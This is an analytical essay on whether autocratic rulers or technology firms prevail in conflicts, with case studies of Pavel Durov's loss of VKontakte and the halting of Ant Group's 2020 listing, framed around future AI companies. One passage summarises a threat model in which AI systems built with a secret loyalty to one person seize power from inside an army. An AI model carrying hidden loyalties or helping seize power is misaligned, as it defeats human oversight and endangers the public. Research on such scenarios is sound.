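# Who dominates when autocracies discipline technology firms, and would AI companies stay junior partners?

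## What does it mean for a ruler or a firm to dominate?

Rulers and large companies trade favours. A ruler can offer contracts, licences and protection from competitors. A company can offer money, jobs, friendly publicity and, increasingly, the technical systems a government uses to monitor and administer a country. The two sometimes come into conflict, and the ruler prevailed in three such cases in Russia and China. In Russia, the founder of the social network VKontakte lost his position in 2014, and the search company Yandex sold its Russian business in 2024. In China, regulators halted the share listing of the payments company Ant Group in 2020.

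Those were quarrels in countries where the ruler already had little to fear from courts or voters. It is less obvious who will give way when a firm has helped a leader gain power and the two later want different things, once the leader no longer needs the firm or thinks he doesn't. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) may face this situation. All fifty of the top-ranked foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products run, come from the United States and China, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls. China is an autocracy. In the United States, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw "clear signs" under the second Trump presidency of the path by which other elected leaders had dismantled democracy step by step. An AI company allied with such a leader might become a junior partner, a firm that profits from the alliance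 but cannot refuse him on matters he cares about. He might also discard the company, or it might come to dominate him.

Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites this definition before adopting a broader one for states and AI companies. A ruler or firm does not dominate the other just by being richer or more famous. Weber's condition about resistance matters because there is almost no evidence about who would win a conflict if the company has never resisted its government, or if the government has never asked for anything the company minded giving.

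### Rulers and their instruments

An aggrandizing executive is an elected or appointed leader who is weakening the courts, legislature, press or rivals that limit him. The phrase comes from Nancy Bermeo's work on elected leaders. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) describes them removing checks one at a time, through legal channels and without a coup. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey is one of its main examples. In 2014 his government gave the justice minister new powers over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and more than three thousand sitting judges lost their posts within six months. Business owners felt the change too. Many media outlets belonged to holding companies that depended on government contracts, and employers fired more than eighty journalists during the 2013 Gezi Park protests alone.

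A consolidated autocracy is a regime in which no court, election or rival organisation can reliably stop the ruler, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin's purges. The political scientist Milan Svolik makes a similar distinction among dictatorships in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. In a "contested" autocracy, the ruler's allies can still threaten to remove him, which restrains him somewhat. An "established" autocrat has so much power that his allies can no longer credibly make that threat. A firm that helps a leader expand his power may therefore find that he needs allies now but no longer needs them in ten years.

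Such leaders rarely have to break the law openly. They can use laws, regulators and courts to concentrate power while keeping legal forms, a practice called autocratic legalism. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele took the term from Javier Corrales's account of Venezuela, according to the IACL-AIDC Blog. Scheppele's essay *Autocratic Legalism* gave it a general meaning. Its model case is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party won 68 per cent of the seats in 2010 with 53 per cent of the vote. A two-thirds majority in parliament could amend the constitution, so the party rewrote it.

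A state disciplines a firm when it makes the firm or its owner obey, through rules, fines, prosecution, forced sale or removal. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* recounts how Chinese authorities barred the ride-hailing company DiDi from taking new customers during the technology crackdown that began in 2020. Expropriation goes further, taking assets or control from an owner without full compensation, including through a forced sale below value. In the Philippines after 1972, for example, Ferdinand Marcos used martial law to seize wealth for himself and his associates.

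A golden share is a small or symbolic stake that carries a veto over important company decisions. In January 2023 a fund under China's internet regulator took 1 per cent of a subsidiary of the e-commerce group Alibaba, and the subsidiary appointed a new director. People familiar with the deal told the NZ Herald that the regulator wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. Democracies use golden shares too. Britain secured one in Royal Mail in 2025, with a veto over moving the company's headquarters or tax domicile, according to Caixin Global's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026). The important questions are which decisions the veto covers and whether a court would hold the government to that list.

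The owner's main defence is exit, the ability to move himself, staff, money or technology beyond the ruler's reach. An AI developer can exit by relocating to a country with weaker rules, and Singh and Reuel point out that even the threat of relocation can deter a government from strict oversight. Exit is seldom complete, because engineers can take most of what makes them valuable abroad but data centres have to stay behind.

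### Four meanings of control

People who say that a state "controls" a company may mean that the state owns the shares, can appoint and dismiss the managers, can veto decisions, or has practical command of the company's data and systems. A state often has some of these powers without the others.

Ownership is the easiest measure of dominance to look up, but the least informative. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015), in *Beyond Ownership*, argue that the Chinese state has less control over the firms it owns, and more control over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. Between 1994 and 2007 it collected no dividends from state-owned enterprises. In 2012 it returned more than 92 per cent of the dividends from central state firms to those firms as subsidies.

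A government can have the power to choose a firm's managers without owning any shares. In March 2009 the Obama administration forced out Rick Wagoner, the chief executive of General Motors, by threatening to withhold further bailout money. The government did not acquire its 60 per cent stake until June. A veto does not require even a golden share. In the early 2000s a nominally private Chinese trade association reviewed and approved the export prices of every vitamin C producer in the country.

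Practical command means being able to read the data, change the system or switch it off. It is the hardest kind of control to see from outside, and probably the most important for AI companies. In 2026 an export-control duty on the American developer Anthropic led businesses that used the affected models through major cloud platforms to lose access all at once. *Sovereign by necessity?* explains that this happened because the duty fell on the supplier of the models, not on the platforms or their customers. A government could cause such a cutoff without owning any of the company. But a state that can order access cut off may still rely on the company's engineers to run the system.

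A ruler can therefore pick a company's managers, block its decisions and command its systems without owning any of it. Anyone who looks only at the share register will call such a company private and overlook the ruler's control.

### Five questions to ask of every case

Since no single measure of control is enough, it helps to put the same questions to each conflict between a ruler and a firm:

1. Who set the terms? A company may negotiate a settlement, or it may learn of one from a regulator's notice.
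2. Could the firm refuse? A refusal that would have cost money is different from one that would have cost the owner his liberty.
3. What did the owner keep? Money, shares, office and the freedom to leave all count, and an owner can lose one and keep another.
4. What did the ruler pay? The price may be cash, but it may also be departed engineers, frightened investors or a worse service.
5. Did the result last? Some defeats reverse themselves when the ruler needs the firm again.

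A case from Milhaupt and Zheng shows why all five are necessary. In March 2010 the agency that holds the Chinese state's shares ordered 78 central state-owned enterprises to leave the property market, where rising house prices had become a political worry. The state both set the terms and owned the firms. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter of the firms had complied, and many of the others had expanded their property businesses. So the firms could refuse in practice, if not in words, and they kept what they had, while the government's housing policy suffered. By then the case looked more like a defeat for the state, although the order alone would have suggested a clear victory.

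Every government makes companies obey rules, so a fine or a blocked deal does not by itself show that a ruler dominates a firm. Such an action is political discipline if a similar firm whose owner had stayed silent would have escaped it, and ordinary regulation if not.

Milhaupt and Zheng describe an episode that looks like plain regulation. Maotai and Wuliangye, two state-owned makers of expensive liquor, lost customers when an anti-corruption campaign targeted official banquets. They set minimum prices and penalised distributors who sold for less. The national price regulator warned both companies that this broke the Antimonopoly Law, and both dropped the policy. The regulator treated them as it would have treated private firms, and its actions had nothing to do with anything an executive had said about the leadership.

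Most contested cases are less clear, because the comparison is with something that did not happen. Investigators have to rely on indirect signs, such as the timing of the action, the treatment of competitors with the same business model, and whether the case fades once the owner apologises. Autocratic legalism makes these signs harder to interpret, since a ruler who works through regulators will usually have a real rule to cite. A regulator may even spend years preparing a sound case and bring it only because the owner gave an unwelcome speech, which makes the action both law enforcement and political punishment.

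### Three possible answers

A firm that foresees trouble might ask its ally for guarantees. But it then faces the commitment problem, which is that a promise is hard to trust if nobody will be able to enforce it when it falls due. The economist Roger Lagunoff explains in the American Economic Association's *The economics of autocratic legalism* (2023) that autocrats would like to give property to their favourites once and then guarantee it, but "they can't tie their own hands without an independent judiciary."

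In *Crony Capitalism*, a study of South Korea and the Philippines, the political scientist David Kang argues that the relative strength of government and business determines who exploits whom. He classifies states as coherent or fractured, and business as concentrated in a few groups or dispersed among many. A coherent state exploits dispersed businesses, while a few big business groups dominate a fractured state. Where the state is coherent and business is concentrated, they become "mutual hostages", each able to hurt the other but deterred by the harm it would suffer in return. Where the state is fractured and business is dispersed, neither can take much from the other. Kang was explaining the exchange of favours for bribes, not the fate of technology firms, but the possible outcomes for AI companies are similar.

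One answer is that the ruler always wins, because he has the police and can change the law during a dispute. Singh and Reuel list several other means he has against an AI company, including access to electricity grids, semiconductors and state-backed computing. Past strength doesn't protect firms either. Before 1972, the Philippine state could not resist the demands of business, but Marcos then destroyed the most dangerous elite families, co-opted others and ignored the rest. Favoured firms may still do very well under such a ruler. *The institutional origins of state–society relations* describes a "crony" arrangement in which tycoons receive lavish favours but remain subservient. These tycoons are junior partners despite their wealth, so a firm's profits are a poor guide to its power.

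Rulers do not always dominate their allies. Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed 205 of them. But these insiders came from the inner circle, the government and the security forces, so the figure is evidence that allies can be dangerous, not evidence that company founders are.

A second answer is that each side depends on the other, and neither dominates for long. Kang's example is South Korea under Park Chung-hee, where a handful of conglomerates paid politicians and received cheap credit, and neither government nor business could dictate to the other. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, reach a compatible result for dictators and their allies in general. Institutions such as parties and legislatures can help the two share power, but only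 when the allies could credibly rebel. On this view, a firm keeps its place until it can no longer hurt the ruler. Such a balance is easy to overlook because two parties who can hurt each other have reason to settle quietly. The conflicts that reach the newspapers may be mostly those in which the firm was weak or misjudged its position, and a list of public defeats would then exaggerate the strength of rulers.

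The remaining possibility is that a firm with rare technology can win. The British East India Company is an old precedent. By the nineteenth century it had a private army and collected taxes, though it ruled abroad and not over the government in London. Milhaupt and Zheng see business influence even in China, where 95 of the 100 largest private firms had a founder or controller who had served in a state or party body. They read this as part of a pattern of "capture", a term they use broadly to include alliances in which business and political elites come to share the same goals. But these memberships are equally consistent with the state having absorbed its entrepreneurs.

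The argument that AI firms could dominate rests less on their wealth than on their technology. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an article on global AI governance, observes that private firms decide much of what happens at the frontier, including what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, although states hold some of the chokepoints. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) goes much further. It argues that the head of an AI company could have its systems built with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person, and that those systems could later seize power from inside an army that had adopted them. This would require armed forces willing to deploy such systems, and AI well beyond what existed when the paper was written in April 2025. The paper also argues that a ruler with sufficiently capable and loyal AI could replace even his closest supporters. Which outcome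 is more likely depends on who controls the systems in practice when the alliance between ruler and firm breaks down, and on whether the ruler can by then copy the technology, seize the machines or hire away the people who run them.

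## How did VKontakte's founder lose his company?

Pavel Durov launched VKontakte, a social network much like Facebook, in October 2006. By August 2011 it had 23.4 million daily visitors, more than twice Facebook's Russian audience. In April 2014, having already sold his shares, he lost his job as chief executive and said he had left Russia for good. The government had not issued a decree or nationalised the company. Durov blamed the security service, while the company cited a resignation letter he had failed to withdraw properly.

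### The protests of 2011

The trouble began with Russia's parliamentary election of 4 December 2011. Observers and voters documented fraud in favour of the ruling party, and the largest protests since the collapse of the Soviet Union followed. Most traditional media ignored the fraud, so people read about it and organised online. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) found that 133 of the 625 cities they studied had protests on the first weekend after the vote. In 87 of those cities, users had set up VKontakte groups or events to organise demonstrations.

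The economists also tried to work out whether the network caused protests or only hosted them. Durov had first opened it to students at his own university, so it caught on early in the towns they came from. The economists compared those towns with the home towns of students who had attended a few years earlier or later. They estimated that a 10 per cent rise in a city's VKontakte users made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19 per cent. Cities with more users also gave the ruling party more votes, so the network apparently helped people who were already angry to coordinate more than it turned people against the government.

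The estimate is less reliable than it first looked. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*, reported that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities. Once they corrected the distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg, the students' home towns no longer predicted where VKontakte was popular, and the method depends on that link. They attribute this to the almost perfect correlation between the two corrected distances, and their results return when they use driving distances instead. That is a reasonable repair, but the exact percentages remain somewhat uncertain.

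Within days of the election, the Federal Security Service (FSB), the successor to the Soviet KGB, asked VKontakte to close protest groups. The company refused, and its spokesman, Vladislav Tsyplukhin, said the FSB had not threatened it, according to Kyiv Post's *Russian site snubs FSB request to block opposition*. The order covered seven groups, and prosecutors summoned Durov after he refused, according to EDRi's *Russian Government's new attempts to censor the Internet* (2011). Part of his argument was that users would leave for foreign competitors such as Facebook if he closed the groups.

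Durov may have been less defiant in private. In March 2013 the opposition newspaper Novaya Gazeta reported on a letter he had allegedly sent to Vladislav Surkov, a senior Kremlin official. Its writer claimed that VKontakte had for several years given the security services thousands of users' phone numbers and IP addresses, according to The Next Web's *Russia’s Vkontakte.ru accused of collaborating with secret service to strangle anti-Putin activity* (2013). Durov denied writing it. But Tsyplukhin, who had announced the refusal in 2011, admitted he had cooperated with the Kremlin and then lied about it.

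### A majority made of borrowed votes

Durov never owned most of VKontakte. He started with 20 per cent, according to Wikipedia's *VK (service)*, and by 2012 he held 12 per cent. The table gives the shareholdings at each step, rounded to the nearest per cent.

| Date | Durov | Mail.ru | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 12% (with 52% of votes) | 40% | Mirilashvili family 40%, Lev Leviev 8% |
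| April 2013 | 12% | 40% | United Capital Partners 48% |
| December 2013 | 0% | 40% | United Capital Partners 48%, Ivan Tavrin 12% |
| April 2014 | 0% | 52% | United Capital Partners 48% |
| September 2014 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Alisher Usmanov, a metals tycoon and Russia's richest man, controlled the internet group Mail.ru. His holding company, USM, had only 18 per cent of Mail.ru's shares but 58 per cent of its votes, according to Interfax's *UCP closes deal to buy 48% of Vkontakte from Mirilashvili, Leviev* (2013). In May 2012 Mail.ru let Durov vote its VKontakte shares along with his own. This gave him 52 per cent of the votes, but Mail.ru owned the shares behind more than three quarters of them.

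In April 2013 Durov's co-founder Vyacheslav Mirilashvili and the finance chief, Lev Leviev, sold their 48 per cent to United Capital Partners (UCP), an investment fund run by Ilya Shcherbovich. The Moscow Times' *UCP Buys 48% of Vkontakte Amid Raids* (2013) reports that investigators searched VKontakte's headquarters the day before UCP announced the deal. They also searched Durov's home. They were looking into a collision that had slightly injured a traffic policeman. Durov denied involvement, and his spokesman said that he didn't own a car. According to Global Voices, the investigators described him only as a witness, and he ignored two summonses.

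Usmanov's company, Mail.ru, had wanted a larger stake itself but couldn't agree on a price with the sellers. In 2013 it still sided with Durov and opposed UCP's purchase, arguing that existing shareholders had the right to buy first, according to TASS's *Russia’s Mail.Ru Group buys 48% in VKontakte for $1.47 billion*.

### The sale and the resignation letter

Durov said that on 13 December 2013 the FSB demanded personal data on the organisers of VKontakte groups for Euromaidan, the protest movement in Kyiv that brought down Ukraine's president two months later. He refused, arguing that Russian jurisdiction did not cover Ukrainian users. He later published what he said was the FSB's two-page letter, which listed 39 users, according to East-West Digital News' *Vkontakte founder forced to resign after revealing anti-Maidan pressure from FSB*.

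That same month he sold his 12 per cent to Ivan Tavrin, the chief executive of MegaFon, a mobile operator that Usmanov controlled. Durov announced the sale in January 2014 and played it down, saying in a statement that the directors listened to him "not because I own a stake but because I created this network" (quoted in The Moscow Times, *Durov Sells Vkontakte Stake to Usmanov Ally*, 2014). By April he was saying instead that he had been forced to give up the shares because he refused to help the FSB.

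The rest took less than six weeks. Durov said prosecutors told him on 13 March to close a group devoted to the opposition politician Alexei Navalny and threatened to block VKontakte if he didn't. On 18 March Mail.ru agreed to buy Tavrin's stake. According to Mail.Ru Group's *Acquisition of Bullion Development Limited* (2014), it intended no "changes to the operational control". Three days after the agreement, Durov submitted his resignation. He announced it on 1 April, then withdrew it on 3 April and called it a joke. The next day Mail.ru completed its purchase, which gave it a majority. In mid-April Durov publicly disclosed the FSB's and the prosecutors' demands.

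On 21 April the company announced that Durov was out, saying that a month had passed since his resignation letter and that he had not withdrawn it properly. Durov replied, according to The Moscow Times, that the board had publicly accepted the withdrawal and only now "suddenly" found a fault in it. His deputy, Boris Dobrodeev, took over with another executive. Dobrodeev had sat on Mail.Ru Group's board until 31 March, according to the group's *Resignation of elected director and appointment of replacement* (2014).

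Owners who wanted to keep Durov could have overlooked a mistake in the paperwork. By April he had no shares to resist with, and Mail.ru held the votes that had once protected him. If state pressure was decisive, it worked by making Durov a liability to the people he depended on, without infringing anyone's property rights.

### Politics or money?

Durov said that VKontakte had passed to Usmanov and to Igor Sechin, an ally of Vladimir Putin and the head of the state-controlled oil company Rosneft. Usmanov's role as a buyer is well documented. One of his executives bought Durov's shares, and Usmanov's company then acquired them, which gave it a majority. Whether he was also doing the Kremlin a favour is unknown.

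The evidence of Sechin's involvement is thin. Shcherbovich sat on Rosneft's board, but UCP said that Sechin was neither its client nor its shareholder, and Global Voices (2014) treated the connection as rumour. UCP also sold its whole stake to Mail.ru that September, so any control Sechin had through UCP didn't last long.

Money explains a good deal of Durov's removal, and both owners, UCP and Mail.ru, had reasons to replace him that had nothing to do with Navalny or Ukraine. UCP had paid an estimated $0.96 billion to $1.32 billion for just under half of VKontakte, which made a net profit of only 53 million roubles in 2013 on revenue of 3.8 billion, according to Mail.Ru Group's *Acquisition of 48% of Vkontakte* (2014). In January 2014, Global Voices reported that Durov's reluctance to run more advertising was supposedly the main cause of conflict among the shareholders. UCP also accused him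 of using VKontakte's resources to build Telegram, his new messaging app, and sued him in April, according to CIO. Mail.ru had been seeking control for years.

Durov may have sold under pressure, but he seems to have got a full price. The Moscow Times reported that his sale to Tavrin probably valued the whole company at $3 billion to $4 billion. UCP sold its stake for $1.47 billion in September 2014, which implies a company value of about $3.1 billion.

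But if Durov described the FSB's letter and the prosecutors' threat accurately, a commercial quarrel can't account for them. It also doesn't easily explain why Usmanov's side let Durov go in 2014, after lending him its votes in 2012 and backing him in 2013. Political pressure would explain that change, but so would Mail.ru's new majority, since Mail.ru no longer needed him as an ally against UCP.

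UCP's response is also hard to explain under the political account. The fund said that it had not approved Durov's dismissal and wanted the board to discuss it. If UCP had been acting for the Kremlin, it should have been pleased to see him go, but as a shareholder whose rival had just gained an advantage, it had an obvious reason to complain.

Most of the evidence for pressure in 2013 and 2014 comes from Durov, who had an interest in telling the story this way because UCP was suing him and he was promoting a messaging app designed to protect users' privacy. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. He lost his job a few days after going public, but that was exactly one month after his resignation letter, when his notice period ended. He may have gone public because he knew the deadline was near. The reports date his share sale to December without giving the day, so he may have sold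 before the FSB made its demand.

Still, other evidence makes his account plausible. The company confirmed the FSB's 2011 request at the time. Russia's media regulator restricted access to Navalny's blog on another site in March 2014, the same month as the alleged demand about Navalny's group, according to The Moscow Times' *Vkontakte Founder Says Sold Shares Due to FSB Pressure*.

Most likely, the shareholders' quarrel made it possible to remove Durov, and his quarrel with the state made him risky to defend. A more obliging founder would probably still have faced UCP's lawsuit, but Usmanov's company had the votes to protect him and would have had less reason to withhold them. If so, the dismissal was political discipline as well as a business dispute. This is an inference, because the letter that Durov published was a request for data and did not call for his removal.

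### From Usmanov to owners close to the state

Mail.ru later renamed itself VK, and Usmanov's side kept a large share of control until December 2021. His company USM then sold its 45 per cent of MF Technologies, a holding company with special voting shares in VK. The buyer was the insurer Sogaz, whose owners included the state gas company Gazprom and the banker Yuri Kovalchuk, an associate of Putin, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian tycoon Usmanov exits VK internet major, Gazprom-related firms get 46%* (2021). By the end of that year, Sogaz and Gazprom-Media each held 45 per cent of MF Technologies and the state conglomerate Rostec held 10 per cent, according to VK. Together the three had 57.3 per cent of VK's votes but only 4.8 per cent of its equity.

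Usmanov said he was leaving while VK's audience and financial results were at their peak, according to ICT.Moscow's *USM to Sell its Stake in VK to SOGAZ* (2021). He may have sold willingly. Dobrodeev also left, and ten days later VK appointed Vladimir Kiriyenko as chief executive. The Moscow Times (2021) noted that his father, Sergei Kiriyenko, was first deputy chief of staff in Putin's administration.

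After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia criminalised public anti-war statements. Many of the remaining opposition users left VK's social network or erased signs of their views, according to *Opponents and proponents of the war in Ukraine in Russian social media* (2023). Many supporters of the war moved there from Facebook and Instagram, which Russia had blocked. VK bought Yandex's news service in 2022.

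VK now runs Max, a messaging app that sellers have had to install on every smartphone and tablet sold in Russia since September 2025. The authorities blocked WhatsApp in February 2026. InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026) found, after nine weeks of testing, that VK can change Max's surveillance features for individual users without their noticing. Durov says that in 2013 the FSB had to write to the company about 39 users and got nothing. Sergei Kiriyenko announced in October 2026 that more than 140 million people used Max, according to RIA Novosti's *Кириенко рассказал о популярности мессенджера "Макс"* (2026).

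### The five questions

Durov's co-owners set the terms of his departure, and he learned of his departure from the press. He was able to refuse the state for a time, keeping his post for more than two years after he publicly rejected the FSB's request in 2011. His refusals were probably one reason he lost the company, though he did not go to prison for them.

Durov kept a good deal. Mail.ru paid Tavrin about $345 million for Durov's former stake, according to East-West Digital News' *Mail.ru Group paid $345 million for its 12% stake in VKontakte* (2014), which gives some idea of what the stake was worth. In the September settlement, his former partners dropped their claims to Telegram and transferred its American companies to him. He was also free, though only outside Russia. His exit was unusually complete because the most valuable things he took were software and engineers.

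The state paid little for VKontakte. Mail.ru paid a total of $2.07 billion to acquire it, borrowing $585 million from Gazprombank for the final purchase. The state's larger loss was Durov and his team, who went on to develop Telegram, which Moscow later struggled to block. VK has also been a poor investment. It lost 12.67 billion roubles in the first half of 2025 and 3.85 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kommersant's *VK впервые с 2022 года показала квартальную чистую прибыль* (2026). Under the 2021 share structure, most of any such loss would fall on investors other than the state-linked owners who control the votes.

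Durov has not regained VKontakte in the twelve years since he lost it in 2014. The state has tightened its hold on the company, and even Usmanov, who benefited from Durov's loss, no longer controls it.

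## Why did Beijing halt Ant Group's listing, and what did it take from the company?

Pavel Durov lost VKontakte partly because other people owned most of the votes he relied on. Jack Ma, by contrast, controlled partnerships that held just over half the shares of Ant Group, the company behind China's largest payment app. In November 2020 the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's share listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due to take place. Over the next three years regulators made Ant rebuild its lending business, Ma gave up his voting control, and the company's estimated value fell by almost three quarters.

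### How Ant made its money

Ant began with Alipay, which Ma's e-commerce company, Alibaba, created in 2004 so that online buyers and sellers who had never met could trust each other with a payment. According to Ant Group's October 2020 prospectus, more than a billion people a year used the app, and 118 trillion yuan of payments passed through Ant's platform in mainland China in the twelve months to June. Users could also buy insurance and invest, and had put 4.1 trillion yuan into investment products through Ant. A third of that was with an Ant subsidiary, Tianhong, whose Yu'e Bao money-market fund held people's spare cash.

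Lending was Ant's largest source of revenue. Users applied for credit in the app, and Ant's software used their data to judge whether they were likely to repay. Ant then arranged the loan, and one of about 100 partner banks usually supplied the money. The bank bore the loss if the borrower defaulted, while Ant collected a fee based on the amount lent. By June 2020 the outstanding loans came to about 1.7 trillion yuan for consumers and 0.4 trillion for small businesses, more than three times the total at the end of 2017. Only about 2 per cent of this was on the books of Ant's own subsidiaries. The rest had been either funded by partner institutions or packaged into securities and sold to investors.

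Banks have to hold capital against the loans they make, so that their shareholders absorb losses before their depositors do. Ant needed very little capital because it kept so few of the loans. It therefore chose the borrowers but bore little of the loss when they defaulted. In *Ant Group's Quiet Return*, Shi Weijun (2026) attributes the crackdown to this moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when someone else bears the losses. Ant said in its prospectus that its partner banks assessed the loans independently. But the banks were paying Ant largely because they couldn't judge borrowers as well as it could, so their assessments offered little reassurance.

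### From the speech to the suspension

Regulators had begun to tighten the rules before Ma criticised them. On 16 September the banking regulator capped the use of asset-backed securities to fund quick consumer credit, according to Axios' *How we got here*. These securities were packaged loans that Ant sold to investors. The securities regulator still approved Ant's listing plan on 18 October, and Hong Kong's exchange followed three days later. Ant set the price of its shares on the evening of 23 October.

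The next day Ma spoke at the Bund Summit, a meeting of bankers and regulators in Shanghai. China's vice-president, Wang Qishan, had sent a recorded address urging the industry to focus on preventing financial risks (Elegant and Chandler, 2020, *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech*). Ma argued nearly the opposite, saying that China hardly had a financial system, so systemic risk was the wrong thing to worry about. He compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to a club for the elderly, and said they were written for the problems of Europe's ageing banks. Regulators, he said, could not "use the way to manage a railway station to manage an airport", in the translation by Interconnected. He accused Chinese banks of a pawnshop mentality because they demanded collateral. He wanted lenders to judge borrowers by their data instead, which was the service Ant sold.

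Ma quoted Xi Jinping twice, both times to support his own argument, and did not attack him. He also told the audience that he had been torn about whether to speak.

Caixin's *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works* (2020) appeared two days later, and state media criticised Ant over the following days. Individual investors still ordered about $2.8 trillion of shares in the Shanghai half of the offering alone (Chen and Frost, 2020, *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group*). Ant planned to raise $34.4 billion, or about $37 billion by Reuters' total, which included an option to sell extra shares in Shanghai. The record for a listing, set by the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2019, was $29.4 billion.

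On Monday 2 November four regulators summoned Ma, Ant's chairman Eric Jing and its chief executive Simon Hu. The four regulators were the central bank and the agencies for banking and insurance, securities, and foreign exchange, according to *Ant Group's IPO suspended* (Shi Jing, 2020). Regulators warned that Ant would face the same restrictions on capital and borrowing as banks. On the same day the government published draft rules that would require Ant to provide at least 30 per cent of the money for the consumer loans it arranged.

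If that requirement had covered all of Ant's consumer lending, Ant's 30 per cent share would have been about 510 billion yuan. Ant had 36 billion yuan of loans on its balance sheet and 215 billion yuan of equity. It could have borrowed some of the difference or arranged fewer loans, but either would have made it less profitable than the business described in the prospectus.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing on the night of 3 November 2020, two days before trading was due to start. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group* (2020) is based on Article 26 of the measures for registering share offerings on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies, and Article 60 of the exchange's own review rules. The exchange said Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing or the requirements for disclosure, because regulators had summoned its controller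 and top executives and Ant had reported "material matters", including a change in financial technology regulation. Ant called off the Hong Kong half of the listing the same day and later refunded investors.

The exchange gave two reasons for the halt, both arising from the state's own actions, and did not accuse Ant of breaking a rule or misleading anyone. This makes the halt look like autocratic legalism. The exchange argued, and repeated in the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021), that the new rules could alter how Ant made its profits and that it would have been irresponsible to let people start trading on an outdated prospectus. That argument is defensible, but it doesn't explain why the regulators waited until investors had placed their orders.

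### What Ant and Ma lost

On 26 December 2020 the four regulators called Ant in again. Pan Gongsheng, a deputy governor of the central bank, said Ant had defied compliance requirements, excluded rivals and harmed consumers, according to the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*. He made five demands of Ant, including that it return to its origins in payments, obtain a licence for its credit-reporting business and form a financial holding company with adequate capital.

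By the next meeting, on 12 April 2021, the plan was more specific. Ant had to cut what the regulators called improper links between Alipay and its two consumer-credit products, Huabei and Jiebei. It also had to bring all its financial businesses into a holding company under the regulators' supervision and shrink Yu'e Bao, according to Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021). The links between products had been central to Ant's growth, because a person paying in Alipay could borrow the money on the spot. Ivy Yang, a former public relations adviser to Ant, told Shi Weijun that the restructuring had dismantled this "seamless loop" of payments, lending and wealth management.

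China's competition regulator separately punished Alibaba, which owned a third of Ant. It opened an investigation in December 2020 and on 10 April 2021 fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 per cent of its Chinese revenue in 2019. The fine was for using its dominant position to impose exclusive arrangements on the businesses it dealt with, according to Alibaba Group's *Administrative Penalty Decision of Anti-Monopoly Investigation*. Alibaba also had to file compliance reports for three years. It told investors it accepted the penalty "with sincerity".

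In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant. He had held 34 per cent of a firm that ran two partnerships, and an agreement with the firm's other owners let him direct the partnerships' combined votes, which by then came to 53.46 per cent of Ant. Alibaba Group (2023) told the Hong Kong exchange that under the new structure ten people, including Ma, divided control of the two partnerships, five to each, so that no shareholder controlled the company. Global Times' *Ant Group optimizes corporate structure as Jack Ma's voting share drops* puts Ma's remaining voting power at 6.208 per cent. This is a fifth of the 31.04 per cent that his partnership holds, though in practice he and four others jointly decide how the whole block votes.

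Ma's shareholding had always been much smaller than his voting power. Elegant and Chandler cited an estimate that the listing would add $27 billion to his fortune, less than 9 per cent of Ant's expected $315 billion valuation. Ma therefore lost far more authority than money when he gave up control. In both of their published lists of demands, the regulators had called for better corporate governance but had not asked him to give up his votes. The change was expropriation if officials required it privately, or a concession made under pressure if Ma volunteered it to end the dispute.

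The state also gained a direct stake in the lending business. On 30 December 2022, regulators approved a $1.5 billion capital increase for Ant's consumer finance unit, which made a company owned by the city of Hangzhou the unit's second-largest shareholder (TechNode, 2023).

In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its affiliates 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), including confiscated income, citing violations in areas from consumer protection to money laundering controls, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). They also ordered Ant to close Xianghubao, a scheme in which members shared one another's medical costs, and to compensate consumers, according to Shine's *Ant Group fined while financial regulators acknowledge progress in rectification*. The fine equaled about a third of Ant's earnings in the first half of 2020. The company lost far more in value, falling from 2.1 trillion yuan on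 the eve of the listing to 567.1 billion in 2023, according to the magazine Caijing.

Ant was still unlisted in August 2026. Alibaba owned a third of it, and nobody had control. Hong Kong requires companies to wait after a change of control before they list. Caixin's *Ant Group Has Passed Hong Kong IPO Waiting Period* (2025) reported that Ant's wait was over, but that its overseas business, the Singapore-based Ant International, would probably list first. Ant International raised about $1.2 billion in July 2026 from investors including Alibaba and Ant, according to Caixin's *Ant International Bags $1.2 Billion Ahead of Potential Hong Kong IPO* (2026). It was seeking a valuation of at least $10 billion, about a thirtieth of the whole group's valuation in the planned 2020 listing. People close to Ant told Caijing in August that it was too early to talk about listing any of its units.

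### Risk, criticism or hidden shareholders?

Much of this could have happened even if Ant's founder had not given his speech. The risk in Ant's lending was real, and the cap on asset-backed securities came more than five weeks before the speech. Regulators probably didn't devise the 30 per cent rule in the nine days between the speech and the rule's publication. Pekingnology's *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group* argues that the demands of December 2020 were too technical to be persecution. In July 2023, regulators also fined Tencent, whose payment service is Alipay's main rival, and its payments subsidiary 2.99 billion yuan.

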